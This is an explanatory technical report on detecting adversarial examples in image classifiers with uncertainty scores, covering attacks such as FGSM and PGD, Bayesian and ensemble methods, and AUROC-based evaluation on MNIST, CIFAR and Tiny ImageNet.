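# Uncertainty quantification methods for detecting adversarial examples: comparisons across MNIST, CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet

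## What is an adversarial example, and why might uncertainty reveal it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. In image recognition, where much of this research takes place, the classifier is usually a neural network that takes in a picture's pixel values and outputs a probability for each class in its training data, such as "cat" or "truck". People often can't see any difference in the altered picture. Uncertainty quantification estimates how reliable a model's prediction is. Since at least 2017, researchers have tried to use these estimates to detect adversarial examples, because unusually high uncertainty about a picture may mean that someone has tampered with it. *USAD* (2026) proposes two new tests of this kind, one of which measures how strongly an image's internal features change in response to a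 little random noise.

The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found such examples for every image they tried, in every network they studied. When they covered handwritten digits with random noise until people could hardly read them, about half were still classified correctly, but changes one sixteenth as large, computed to cause errors, reduced accuracy to zero. The weakness remains after a decade of work on it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined a standard network that labels 94.78% of clean test photographs correctly but none under attack.

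### The budget and the attacks

Adding a change δ to a clean image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, gives the image x + δ. This image is adversarial if the network's most probable class for it is wrong and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Researchers usually measure size by the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm), which allows every pixel to change by up to ε. Others use Euclidean distance (L2) or the number of altered pixels (L0).

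*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The second figure is still the most common choice for CIFAR-10. The MNIST budget is much larger, but MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and people can still read a digit after changes of that size.

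Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct class, θ is the network's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the correct class receives less probability. For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction of change that raises the loss and the rate at which the loss rises. FGSM uses only the direction and moves every pixel value by ε.

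Goodfellow and colleagues explain that so crude a step works because many small changes add up. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every pixel value by ε in the unfavourable direction shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n, even though no value moves by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so an ε of 8/255 shifts the sum by about 96m, as much as changing 96 values of average weight from 0 to 1.

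Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues began each run at a random point within this limit, then took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and up to 20 steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Without the random start, the procedure is the basic iterative method (BIM). The extra steps make the attack stronger. In 2017, one of their CIFAR-10 networks had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

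The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for the smallest change that makes the model predict a chosen wrong class. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that applies until the model predicts that class. This takes far more computation than FGSM. To compare versions of the attack, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of the constant that balances the two terms. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes the attack as generally more powerful than FGSM.

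### Rejecting an input instead of reading it correctly

A defender can respond in two ways. One is to make the network classify altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues attempted this with the CIFAR-10 network that scored 45.8%, which they had trained on PGD images. Later networks do better. A 2023 network that Salvatore and colleagues studied reaches 71.07% under a standard battery of attacks, which still leaves more than a quarter of the test images misclassified.

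Detection has a more modest goal than robust classification. A detector computes a score for each input, and the system rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose an attacker alters a 7 so that the network reads it as a 1. A robust classifier must still output 7, but a detector succeeds if the system returns no digit. *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) calls this response a "don't know". Some clean inputs also score above the threshold, and lowering it catches more attacks but rejects more clean inputs.

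An attack on a system with a detector must therefore both change the prediction and escape detection, which is how Malinin and Gales (2018) define a successful attack in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, disputes the idea that refusing to answer is much easier than answering correctly.

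### The case for uncertainty

Nearly every way of filling a grid with pixel values looks like static. According to what *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) and many other papers call the manifold hypothesis, the few that show a tree or a cat lie along a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Turning the cat's head or changing the light moves the image along this surface, while changing pixels independently of one another moves it off the surface.

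Malinin and Gales add that training uses images on the surface to set the boundaries between classes, but these boundaries continue into the empty space on either side, where no training image constrains them. A photograph of a cat may therefore be far from any dog along the surface, yet close to an off-surface region that the classifier labels "dog". On this view, which this report calls the off-surface hypothesis, an attack succeeds by moving the image off the surface into such a region. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) built an early detector on the same intuition in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*.

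Even if attacks do leave the surface, their distance from it is hard to measure. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give two reasons. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike, and models of how probable an image is are hard to scale to so many dimensions. Smith and Gal propose using the classifier's own uncertainty as a proxy for this distance. Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. These settings should agree on images like those in the training set, because they all fit that data, but they need not agree elsewhere. A Bayesian neural network makes this disagreement measurable because it has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set.

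Disagreement of this sort is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right and which more data could reduce. For example, if every 7 in the training set is plain, a network may be uncertain about a 7 with a bar through the stem. Adding a few hundred barred 7s to the training set would resolve that uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data. Smith and Gal's example is a digit that could be either a 1 or a 7, for which the best possible prediction is an even split however many digits the network has seen.

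If adversarial examples lie off the surface formed by the training data, they should raise a model's epistemic uncertainty. A score that mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty will also flag a sloppily written 1 that hasn't been altered.

### Where the argument can fail

Nobody has settled whether attacks leave the surface. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) cites several earlier papers that concluded they do, based on geometric arguments and experiments on synthetic data and small image sets. A survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), found no evidence for the claim and noted that detectors built on it worked poorly. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reported that attacks confined approximately to the surface succeeded more often than attacks that left it. The confinement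 was only approximate because the true surface is unknown. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes the question as so hard to decide for natural photographs that it uses artificial images made for the purpose.

Some adversarial examples must lie on the surface formed by ordinary pictures, because every classifier gets some ordinary pictures wrong and an attacker may find one of those close to the original. Malinin and Gales regard such cases as unavoidable.

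Measurements by Salvatore and colleagues in 2026 give some reason to think that most attacks move an image off the surface of natural images. They estimate that the natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only 10 to 20 dimensions out of 3,072, so almost any direction leads off the surface. But an attack can leave the surface without going far. If it changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255, the image moves a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, while two images of pure random noise are typically about 23 apart. For a detector to work, uncertainty has to rise steeply within the short distance the attack covers.

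The most doubtful premise is that a network's uncertainty is high far from its training data. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, reported what they called initial results that fit this premise. The uncertainty of their approximately Bayesian networks kept increasing away from the data, while an ordinary network was overconfident on adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported the same overconfidence in 2014, when one of the ordinary networks they attacked misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

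Salvatore and colleagues later started from images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until a standard CIFAR-10 network gave a chosen class more than 90% probability. The resulting images still looked like noise to a person, and they varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions. Since the starting noise already varies in every direction, a count this high suggests that the search did not have to go far before the network became confident. This fits their distance measurements, which show that the more dimensions a network's confident region has, the closer it lies to a random starting point. So a standard network does not have a broad region of uncertainty around its training data that adversarial examples would fall into.

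This is strong evidence against using a single network's top probability to detect adversarial examples. It bears less directly on Bayesian methods, because Salvatore and colleagues did not measure disagreement between models, and several models could each be confident about a noise image while naming different classes. Smith and Gal did examine disagreement, in an MNIST network with dropout (randomly switching off units, which approximates a Bayesian network and takes little compute). The uncertainty estimates were sensible close to the data, but further out Smith and Gal found what they call "holes", including a meaningless scrawl that the network classified as a 2 with high confidence. Combining several such networks closed some of the holes. How well a given approximation covers the space around the data therefore has to be tested by experiment.

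An attack can also lower the uncertainty score that is meant to reveal it. Most attacks raise the probability of a wrong class, and a prediction with one dominant class looks certain. Smith and Gal point out that this can lower the score even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner's attack also has a setting for how much the wrong class should win by, so an attacker can deliberately make the wrong prediction more confident.

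### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack targets only the classifier. An attacker who knows about the detector can instead use an adaptive attack, which targets both. For example, the attacker can add the detector's score to the quantity that PGD minimises, so that each step makes the image look more like the wrong class and less suspicious. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require the attacker to construct the adaptive attack after the defender has fully specified the defence. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker can adapt the attack again.

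Terminology varies between papers. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, use the terms zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries. They use "white box" for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, so a white-box attack in their sense can still be static. Wang and colleagues reserve "white box" for attackers who also know the defence.

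A good result against static attacks shows that existing attacks leave a trace, but not whether an attacker could remove it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties researchers had believed were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. Even an evaluation that includes an adaptive attack can mislead if the attack is weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

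### The four datasets

Most of the comparisons in this report use four collections of small images.

| Dataset | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Training images per class | Test images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 10 | about 6,000 | about 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
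| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 500 | 50 (plus 50 for validation) |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, with slightly different numbers of images in each class. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and total number of images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so researchers can vary the difficulty of the task without changing the format. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose usual version has 1,000 classes. It serves as a step towards the full dataset that takes less computation.

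Some papers give the size of Tiny ImageNet as 110,000 images and others as 120,000, mainly because its organisers never released the labels for the 10,000 test images. Researchers generally evaluate on the 10,000 validation images instead, and many call these the test set. Both totals include the same 100,000 training images.

MNIST, CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet are popular largely because their small images keep the computation manageable for a university laboratory. An ensemble requires training several networks, PGD needs a new gradient for every step on every image, and a method that samples its predictions multiplies the computation again. Shared datasets also make results easier to compare, although a detector that works on digits may not work on larger images with more classes.

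## How do the main methods compute an uncertainty score?

Computing an uncertainty score takes two steps. First, a method such as MC dropout (repeated predictions from a network with dropout) produces class probabilities for an image, often several sets of them. Then a formula reduces these to a single number. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) organize their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, around these two steps because the same formulas work with any method that supplies several predictions. A detection result for "MC dropout" therefore applies only to dropout combined with one particular formula, and another formula may give a different result from the same predictions.

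### The top probability of a single network

The last layer of a classifier computes a number z, the logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k)

The maximum softmax probability is the largest of the class probabilities that the network outputs. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) calls it confidence and gives the example of a network that outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), where it is 0.7. A detector can use 1 minus this value, so that a higher score means a more suspicious image. This method doesn't change training, and the network already computes the probabilities to classify the image.

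Softmax turns even modest gaps between logits into extreme probabilities. With two classes, a gap of 3 gives the larger logit a probability of 95%, and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8%. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketch a network that fits its training data but whose logit keeps growing beyond it, so a point far from all the data gets a probability of 1. Other functions that fit the same data may take different values at that point. If one function puts a class's logit 6 above the other class's and another puts it 2 below, the class gets probabilities of 0.998 and 0.119, which average to a much less certain 0.56. A single network represents only one of these functions, so its output can't show how much they differ.

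### Four formulas for several models

Bayesian neural networks make the spread explicit. The designer chooses a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w before training, and Bayes' rule combines it with the training data D:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

The result is the posterior, which gives high probability to weights that fit the data and are also likely under the prior. The ideal prediction averages over every possible setting of the weights, in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a neural network, so most methods draw T settings and average their predictions. If p_t is the list of class probabilities from sampled model t, the averaged prediction is

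p̄ = (1/T) Σₜ p_t

Smith and Gal compare four ways of turning these predictions into a score. With C classes, they are:

- predictive entropy: H(p̄) = −Σ_c p̄_c ln p̄_c
- expected entropy: E = (1/T) Σₜ H(p_t)
- mutual information: I = H(p̄) − E
- softmax variance: V = (1/C) Σ_c (1/T) Σₜ (p_tc − p̄_c)²

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C, when every class is equally likely. The maximum is 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 5.30 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Rearranging the definition of mutual information gives the usual decomposition of uncertainty:

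H(p̄) = E + I

Predictive entropy is the total uncertainty. Expected entropy represents the aleatoric part and is high when the individual models' predictions are uncertain. Mutual information represents the epistemic part and is high when the models' predictions differ. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) gives an equivalent form in which mutual information is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the models' predictions from p̄. KL divergence, Σ_c p_c ln(p_c/q_c), measures how far a distribution p departs from a distribution q. It is never negative and is 0 only when the two are identical.

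Two models and two classes are enough to show how the scores behave:

| Situation | Model 1 | Model 2 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Softmax variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident disagreement | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 0.240 |
| Confident agreement | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

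A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 should leave both models undecided. Under the off-surface hypothesis, the models should confidently disagree on an adversarial example. Their predictions average to (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so predictive entropy is 0.693 either way and can't distinguish an ambiguous digit from an attack. Mutual information can, because it subtracts the uncertainty that each model has on its own.

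For an easy clean image, the sampled models normally all give the same prediction with high confidence. An attack can also make them all give the same wrong prediction with high confidence. The probabilities are then identical to those for a clean image, so no score computed only from them, including predictive entropy and mutual information, can detect the attack. Sampling more models helps only if the attack fails on some of the additional ones.

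Smith and Gal also point out that mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, since expected entropy is never negative. So if an attack makes the averaged prediction confident, mutual information must also be low. With two classes and an averaged prediction of (0.99, 0.01), it is at most 0.056 nats.

The number of models also limits mutual information, which measures how much a label would reveal about which model is right. Identifying one of T equally weighted models takes only ln T of information, so mutual information cannot exceed ln T. For five models the limit is 1.61, well below the 5.30 that predictive entropy can reach on Tiny ImageNet.

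Smith and Gal derive softmax variance from mutual information. They replace the logarithms with a series and find that its leading term equals the variance multiplied by the number of classes. Under confident disagreement, this term is 0.480, while the true mutual information is 0.637. The approximation is rough, but both scores are 0 when the models agree and grow as their predictions diverge.

Gillis and Trappenberg relay the objection that mutual information stays low when models disagree but are each unsure. If one model outputs (0.6, 0.4) and the other (0.4, 0.6), mutual information is only 0.020, even though they favour different classes. One proposed replacement averages the KL divergence over all pairs of models. It is still 0 under confident agreement and gives 2.25 for confident disagreement. However, it has no upper limit, so one model that assigns almost no probability to some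 class can dominate the score.

The formulas also separate "aleatoric" from "epistemic" uncertainty less cleanly than those names suggest. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh measured the rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 when both put the images in the same order. It was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods they tested on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve on CIFAR-10. Some overlap is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rare in ImageNet, but they estimate that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. Schweighofer and colleagues found in the same year that the overlap between measures depends heavily on whether the images resemble the training data. Subtracting expected entropy may therefore remove less of the ambiguity in real photographs than the two-model example suggests.

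### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

All of these formulas need sampled models, and the methods differ mainly in where those samples come from. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the true posterior, because its samples converge on it if the procedure runs long enough. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) compares HMC to a particle sliding over a surface whose shape comes from the posterior.

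The procedure starts from one set of weights and gives it a random push. It then simulates the resulting motion in many small "leapfrog" steps, each of which needs the gradient of the loss over the whole training set. At the end of the trajectory, the procedure uses a random test to accept or reject the new weights, which corrects for errors in the simulation. Accepted weights become the next sample and the start of the next trajectory. The user discards the early samples, then runs every remaining network on each test image.

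This takes an enormous amount of computation. For CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues used 512 Google TPU chips and a 20-layer network. Each sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps, and they ran three chains of 290 samples each, discarding the first 50. That comes to about 61 million passes through the training set, while ordinary training might take 200. Even so, only about 91% of the predicted test probabilities met their criterion for agreement between chains.

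Smaller experiments have to use less computation. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) ran HMC on 10,000 MNIST training images with 20 leapfrog steps of size 0.001 per sample. Each trajectory was therefore 0.02 long, compared with about 0.7 for Izmailov and colleagues, who found that longer trajectories made successive samples less alike and predictions more accurate. The two groups used different networks and data, so the lengths aren't strictly comparable, but a detection result labelled "HMC" may still come from samples less varied than the true posterior would give.

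Stochastic-gradient versions need less computation because they compute each gradient on a small batch of images and usually skip the accept-or-reject test, which biases the samples. They are still slower than ordinary training. In *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), a CIFAR-10 run took about 4.5 hours, compared with half an hour for ordinary training.

### Variational inference

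Variational inference replaces this sampling during training with optimisation. It starts from a simple family of distributions q(w) and adjusts q to match the posterior as closely as the family allows. The best-known version for neural networks is Bayes by Backprop, from *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). It usually gives each weight an independent normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training adjusts μ and a second number ρ, then computes σ = ln(1 + exp(ρ)), which keeps σ positive (*BBQ-Networks*, 2016).

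In each training step, the program draws a random value for every weight, computes the predictions for a batch of images, and follows the gradient to increase

F(q) = E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The expectation is high when weights drawn from q fit the training data. The KL term penalises q for departing from the prior, which stops training from shrinking every σ to zero. At test time, the program draws T sets of weights from q and runs the image through the network once with each set.

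Variational inference stores a mean and a spread for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. Gillis and Trappenberg estimate that training takes about twice as much computation as for an ordinary network. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the method's large computational saving over HMC to fewer passes through the network. Variational inference makes one gradient update per batch, while every HMC trajectory requires many full passes.

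Independent normal distributions give a cruder posterior because they cover only the area around a single solution. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that such methods systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty.

Very different weights can define the same function, and it is hard to say what a prior over millions of weights implies about predictions. Function-space variational inference, a newer method, therefore optimises over the functions that the weights produce, as Feng and colleagues describe it. Its penalty measures how far the network's distribution of outputs is from the one expected under a prior. Comparing outputs on every possible image is impossible, so training uses batches of "context" images. Feng and colleagues used 128 per batch for an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) and 16 for a small one.

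The context images add computation to each training step, and the choice of images affects where the network becomes uncertain. At test time, the method draws the weights T times and runs one forward pass per draw, as the weight-space version does.

### MC dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. During training, each unit has a fixed chance of having its output set to zero for a given example. An ordinary dropout network uses every unit at test time and makes one prediction. MC dropout keeps dropping units at random at test time and runs the same image T times, with a different set of units missing each time. Each pass counts as a sampled model, and the T predictions are the p_1 to p_T in the formulas.

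Gal and Ghahramani gave MC dropout a Bayesian justification. Dropping a unit is equivalent to setting a column of a weight matrix to zero, so dropout defines a distribution over weights. They proved that training with dropout brings this distribution closer to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places probabilities directly on functions. MC dropout is therefore a form of variational inference, but it stores only one set of weights and requires no change to training.

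Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, find the Bayesian interpretation of dropout less convincing when the designer fixes the dropout rate in advance. A posterior has to depend on the training data, but a fixed rate adds the same amount of randomness however much data there is. They regard dropout as an average over many networks that share weights.

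This sharing may make adversarial examples harder to detect. Gillis and Trappenberg describe the sub-networks as highly correlated, and an attack that fools one will probably fool many others, which would then agree confidently. A higher dropout rate makes the sub-networks differ more, but it also changes how strongly dropout regularizes training, so the designer can't adjust the uncertainty separately.

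This method requires training only one network, and any existing network trained with dropout can be used. Prediction takes T passes (Feng and colleagues used 100), which can run at the same time on a computer with enough capacity. If the network uses batch normalisation, it rescales a layer's values during training using averages over a batch of images. Feng and colleagues recommend freezing these averages at test time while leaving dropout on. Otherwise, an image's score can depend on which other images are in its batch.

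### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation also starts from an ordinary trained network. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Daxberger and colleagues show that this penalty corresponds to a normal prior and the usual classification loss to the likelihood p(D | w), so training already searches for a peak of the posterior. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around that peak:

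q(w) = N(ŵ, A⁻¹)

Here ŵ denotes the trained weights and A is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The distribution is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because changing the weights quickly worsens the fit to the data, and wide in flat directions, where many settings fit about equally well.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that the matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries. The usual remedy is to treat only the last layer as uncertain and keep all earlier layers fixed. For ten classes, that layer has 5,130 weights, and the matrix shrinks to about 26 million entries. Daxberger and colleagues recommend this version as the default, with a further approximation that splits the matrix into smaller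 factors.

To make a prediction, the program can sample several versions of the last layer. This takes little computation because the earlier layers run only once. Daxberger and colleagues generally prefer a closed-form approximation that gives the averaged class probabilities without sampling. Those probabilities are enough to compute predictive entropy, but mutual information also requires the individual models' predictions or a formula for their distribution.

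Gillis and Trappenberg point out that fixing the earlier layers leaves out any uncertainty about the features they extract. This is a particular concern for adversarial images because each sampled last layer receives the same altered features. If those features resemble a typical example of the wrong class, the sampled layers will probably make similar predictions.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains several complete networks, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five. Each network starts from different random weights and goes through the whole training set in a different random order. At test time every network classifies the image, and the five predictions are p_1 to p_5 in the formulas.

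Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that training each network in an ensemble on a random resample of the data, a standard way to make the networks differ, reduced performance. The usual resample contains only about 63% of the distinct images, and neural networks benefit from more data. Random initial weights and shuffled training data made the networks differ enough.

In the ensemble recipe, each network can optionally train on FGSM images as well as clean ones, with a perturbation budget of 1% of the input range. That is about a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but it still amounts to training against weak attacks. A comparison should state whether its ensemble used this option, since readers might otherwise attribute any benefit from it to combining networks.

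According to Gillis and Trappenberg, ensembles work well because different starting points lead to solutions in separate regions of the weight space, while dropout and most variational methods stay near one solution. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented the ensemble as an alternative to Bayesian networks, but later evidence suggests it approximates one reasonably well. Using the HMC samples from 2021, Izmailov and colleagues found that ensemble predictions were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference, and about as close as those of a common stochastic-gradient sampler.

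Despite this variety, the five networks may still agree about an adversarial example, because they all learn from the same images, usually with the same architecture. An attacker can also use the average of their predictions to find a change to the image that fools all of them.

### Dirichlet-based networks

Sampling is unnecessary if one network outputs a whole distribution over class probabilities. A Dirichlet-based network does this in a single pass. Instead of one probability per class, it outputs one positive number α_c per class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution:

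density(p) ∝ Π_c p_c^(α_c − 1)

The sum of the numbers, α₀, controls how tightly the distribution concentrates around its mean. The mean probability of class c is α_c/α₀. Mucsányi and colleagues note that every term of the entropy decomposition then has an exact formula. Expected entropy, for example, is

E = Σ_c (α_c/α₀) [ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(α_c + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

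Suppose a two-class network outputs (100, 100) for one image and (1, 1) for another. Both outputs have a mean of (0.5, 0.5) and a predictive entropy of 0.693. The distribution for (100, 100) concentrates near an even split, which suggests an ambiguous image, and its mutual information is 0.002. The distribution for (1, 1) is flat, so it favors no probabilities over others, and its mutual information is 0.193.

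Ordinary labels state only the correct class, so the network needs some other guide to how large α₀ should be. Gillis and Trappenberg describe three approaches:

- Evidential networks treat the outputs as evidence for each class, with a penalty in the loss that controls how much they concentrate.
- Prior networks, which Malinin and Gales developed, also train on unfamiliar images for which the distribution should be flat.
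- Posterior networks estimate how common an image's internal features are in the training data and reduce α₀ for rare ones.

Gillis and Trappenberg report that evidential networks are sensitive to the penalty and can be overconfident far from the training data. Prior networks avoid this overconfidence only to the extent that their extra training images resemble the images they later receive. An attacker also has to fool only one network. If the altered image produces a large α for the wrong class and a small α for every other class, predictive entropy and mutual information are both low.

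### Detectors that use internal features

Another group of detectors measures how unusual an image looks inside the network. A network's later layers represent each image as a list of numbers, its features, and images of the same class tend to have similar features. The Mahalanobis method computes the mean features μ_c of each class in the training set and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features normally vary. Its basic score is the distance from the image's features h(x) to the nearest class:

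d(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The covariance gives a difference more weight in directions where the features vary little. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, the full method also adds a small gradient-based change to each input to make unfamiliar images easier to separate.

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) trains the network to place each class around a centre, then uses an image's distance to the centres as its uncertainty score. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) fits a density to the features and treats an image as epistemically uncertain if its features fall in a sparse region. It measures aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the softmax output.

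Distance and density scores can in principle separate images that the four formulas can't. Two images with class probabilities of (0.99, 0.01) may have quite different features, because the last layer discards most of the information when it reduces the features to two numbers. An adversarial example could therefore be far from every class centre even when all sampled models agree on its class. This isn't guaranteed, however, and an adaptive attack can also be designed to produce features like those of ordinary images.

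The measurements differ in practice too. In the 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with how much human annotators disagreed about an image, while nearly all other methods correlated with it at about 0.37 to 0.46. The groups overlap, though. Gillis and Trappenberg count DUQ and DDU as uncertainty methods, and posterior networks use feature density to set their class probabilities.

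### What each method costs

The table compares each method's computational requirements with those of one ordinary network. T is the number of sampled predictions, and M is the number of networks in an ensemble.

| Method | Training | Work per test image | Draws several models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 network | 1 pass | No |
| MC dropout | 1 network | T passes | Yes |
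| Deep ensemble | M networks | M passes | Yes |
| Weight-space variational inference | about 2 times | T passes | Yes |
| Function-space variational inference | extra passes for context images | T passes | Yes |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | up to hundreds of thousands of times | T passes | Yes |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 network, plus the curvature | 1 pass, plus optional last-layer samples | Optional |
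| Dirichlet-based network | 1 network, sometimes with extra data | 1 pass | No |
| Feature distance or density | 1 network, plus fitting the features | 1 pass | No |

Measured times depend on the settings. In 2021, Daxberger and colleagues found that ensembles, variational inference and a stochastic-gradient version of HMC took between two and five times as long as a single network, while last-layer Laplace added almost no time. Memory use also differs, since an ensemble of five stores five networks, while MC dropout stores one however many passes it makes.

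Sampling also increases the computation an attack needs, which limits how thoroughly researchers can test these methods. An attack on an averaged prediction has to compute gradients through several sampled models at every step. Feng and colleagues used 10 samples in each of 40 PGD steps, or 400 forward and backward passes per image. For the 10,000 MNIST test images, that comes to 4 million passes, compared with 400,000 for the same attack on a single network.

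## How is a detector scored, and which choices change the score?

At a given rejection threshold, the detection rate is the share of adversarial images that score above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images that do. Most papers summarise these rates across all thresholds in one number, which depends on the summary method and on which images they include in the test.

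### AUROC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. AUROC, the area under this curve, equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three adversarial images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three clean images score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. A perfect detector reaches 1, and random scores give 0.5.

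AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so measuring entropy in bits instead of nats doesn't change it. The proportion of adversarial images in the test set doesn't affect it either.

Some papers use AUROC for a different comparison. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its own method has an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 83.3% on clean images alone and 79.3% on PGD images alone. Each test contains only one kind of image, so these figures must measure how well uncertainty separates wrong predictions from right ones, not whether uncertainty is higher for attacked images than for clean ones.

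### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

AUROC is also the average detection rate over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Half of that range is above 50%, where a detector would reject most clean images, and only a hundredth is below 1%. Papers therefore often also report the detection rate at one stated false positive rate, such as 5%.

A detector can score well on one of these measures and poorly on the other. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), the maximum softmax probability of a CIFAR-10 network distinguished CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.899. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, it caught only 32% of the house numbers. The results table lists the 32% as the "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate" because the CIFAR-10 images count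 as the positives.

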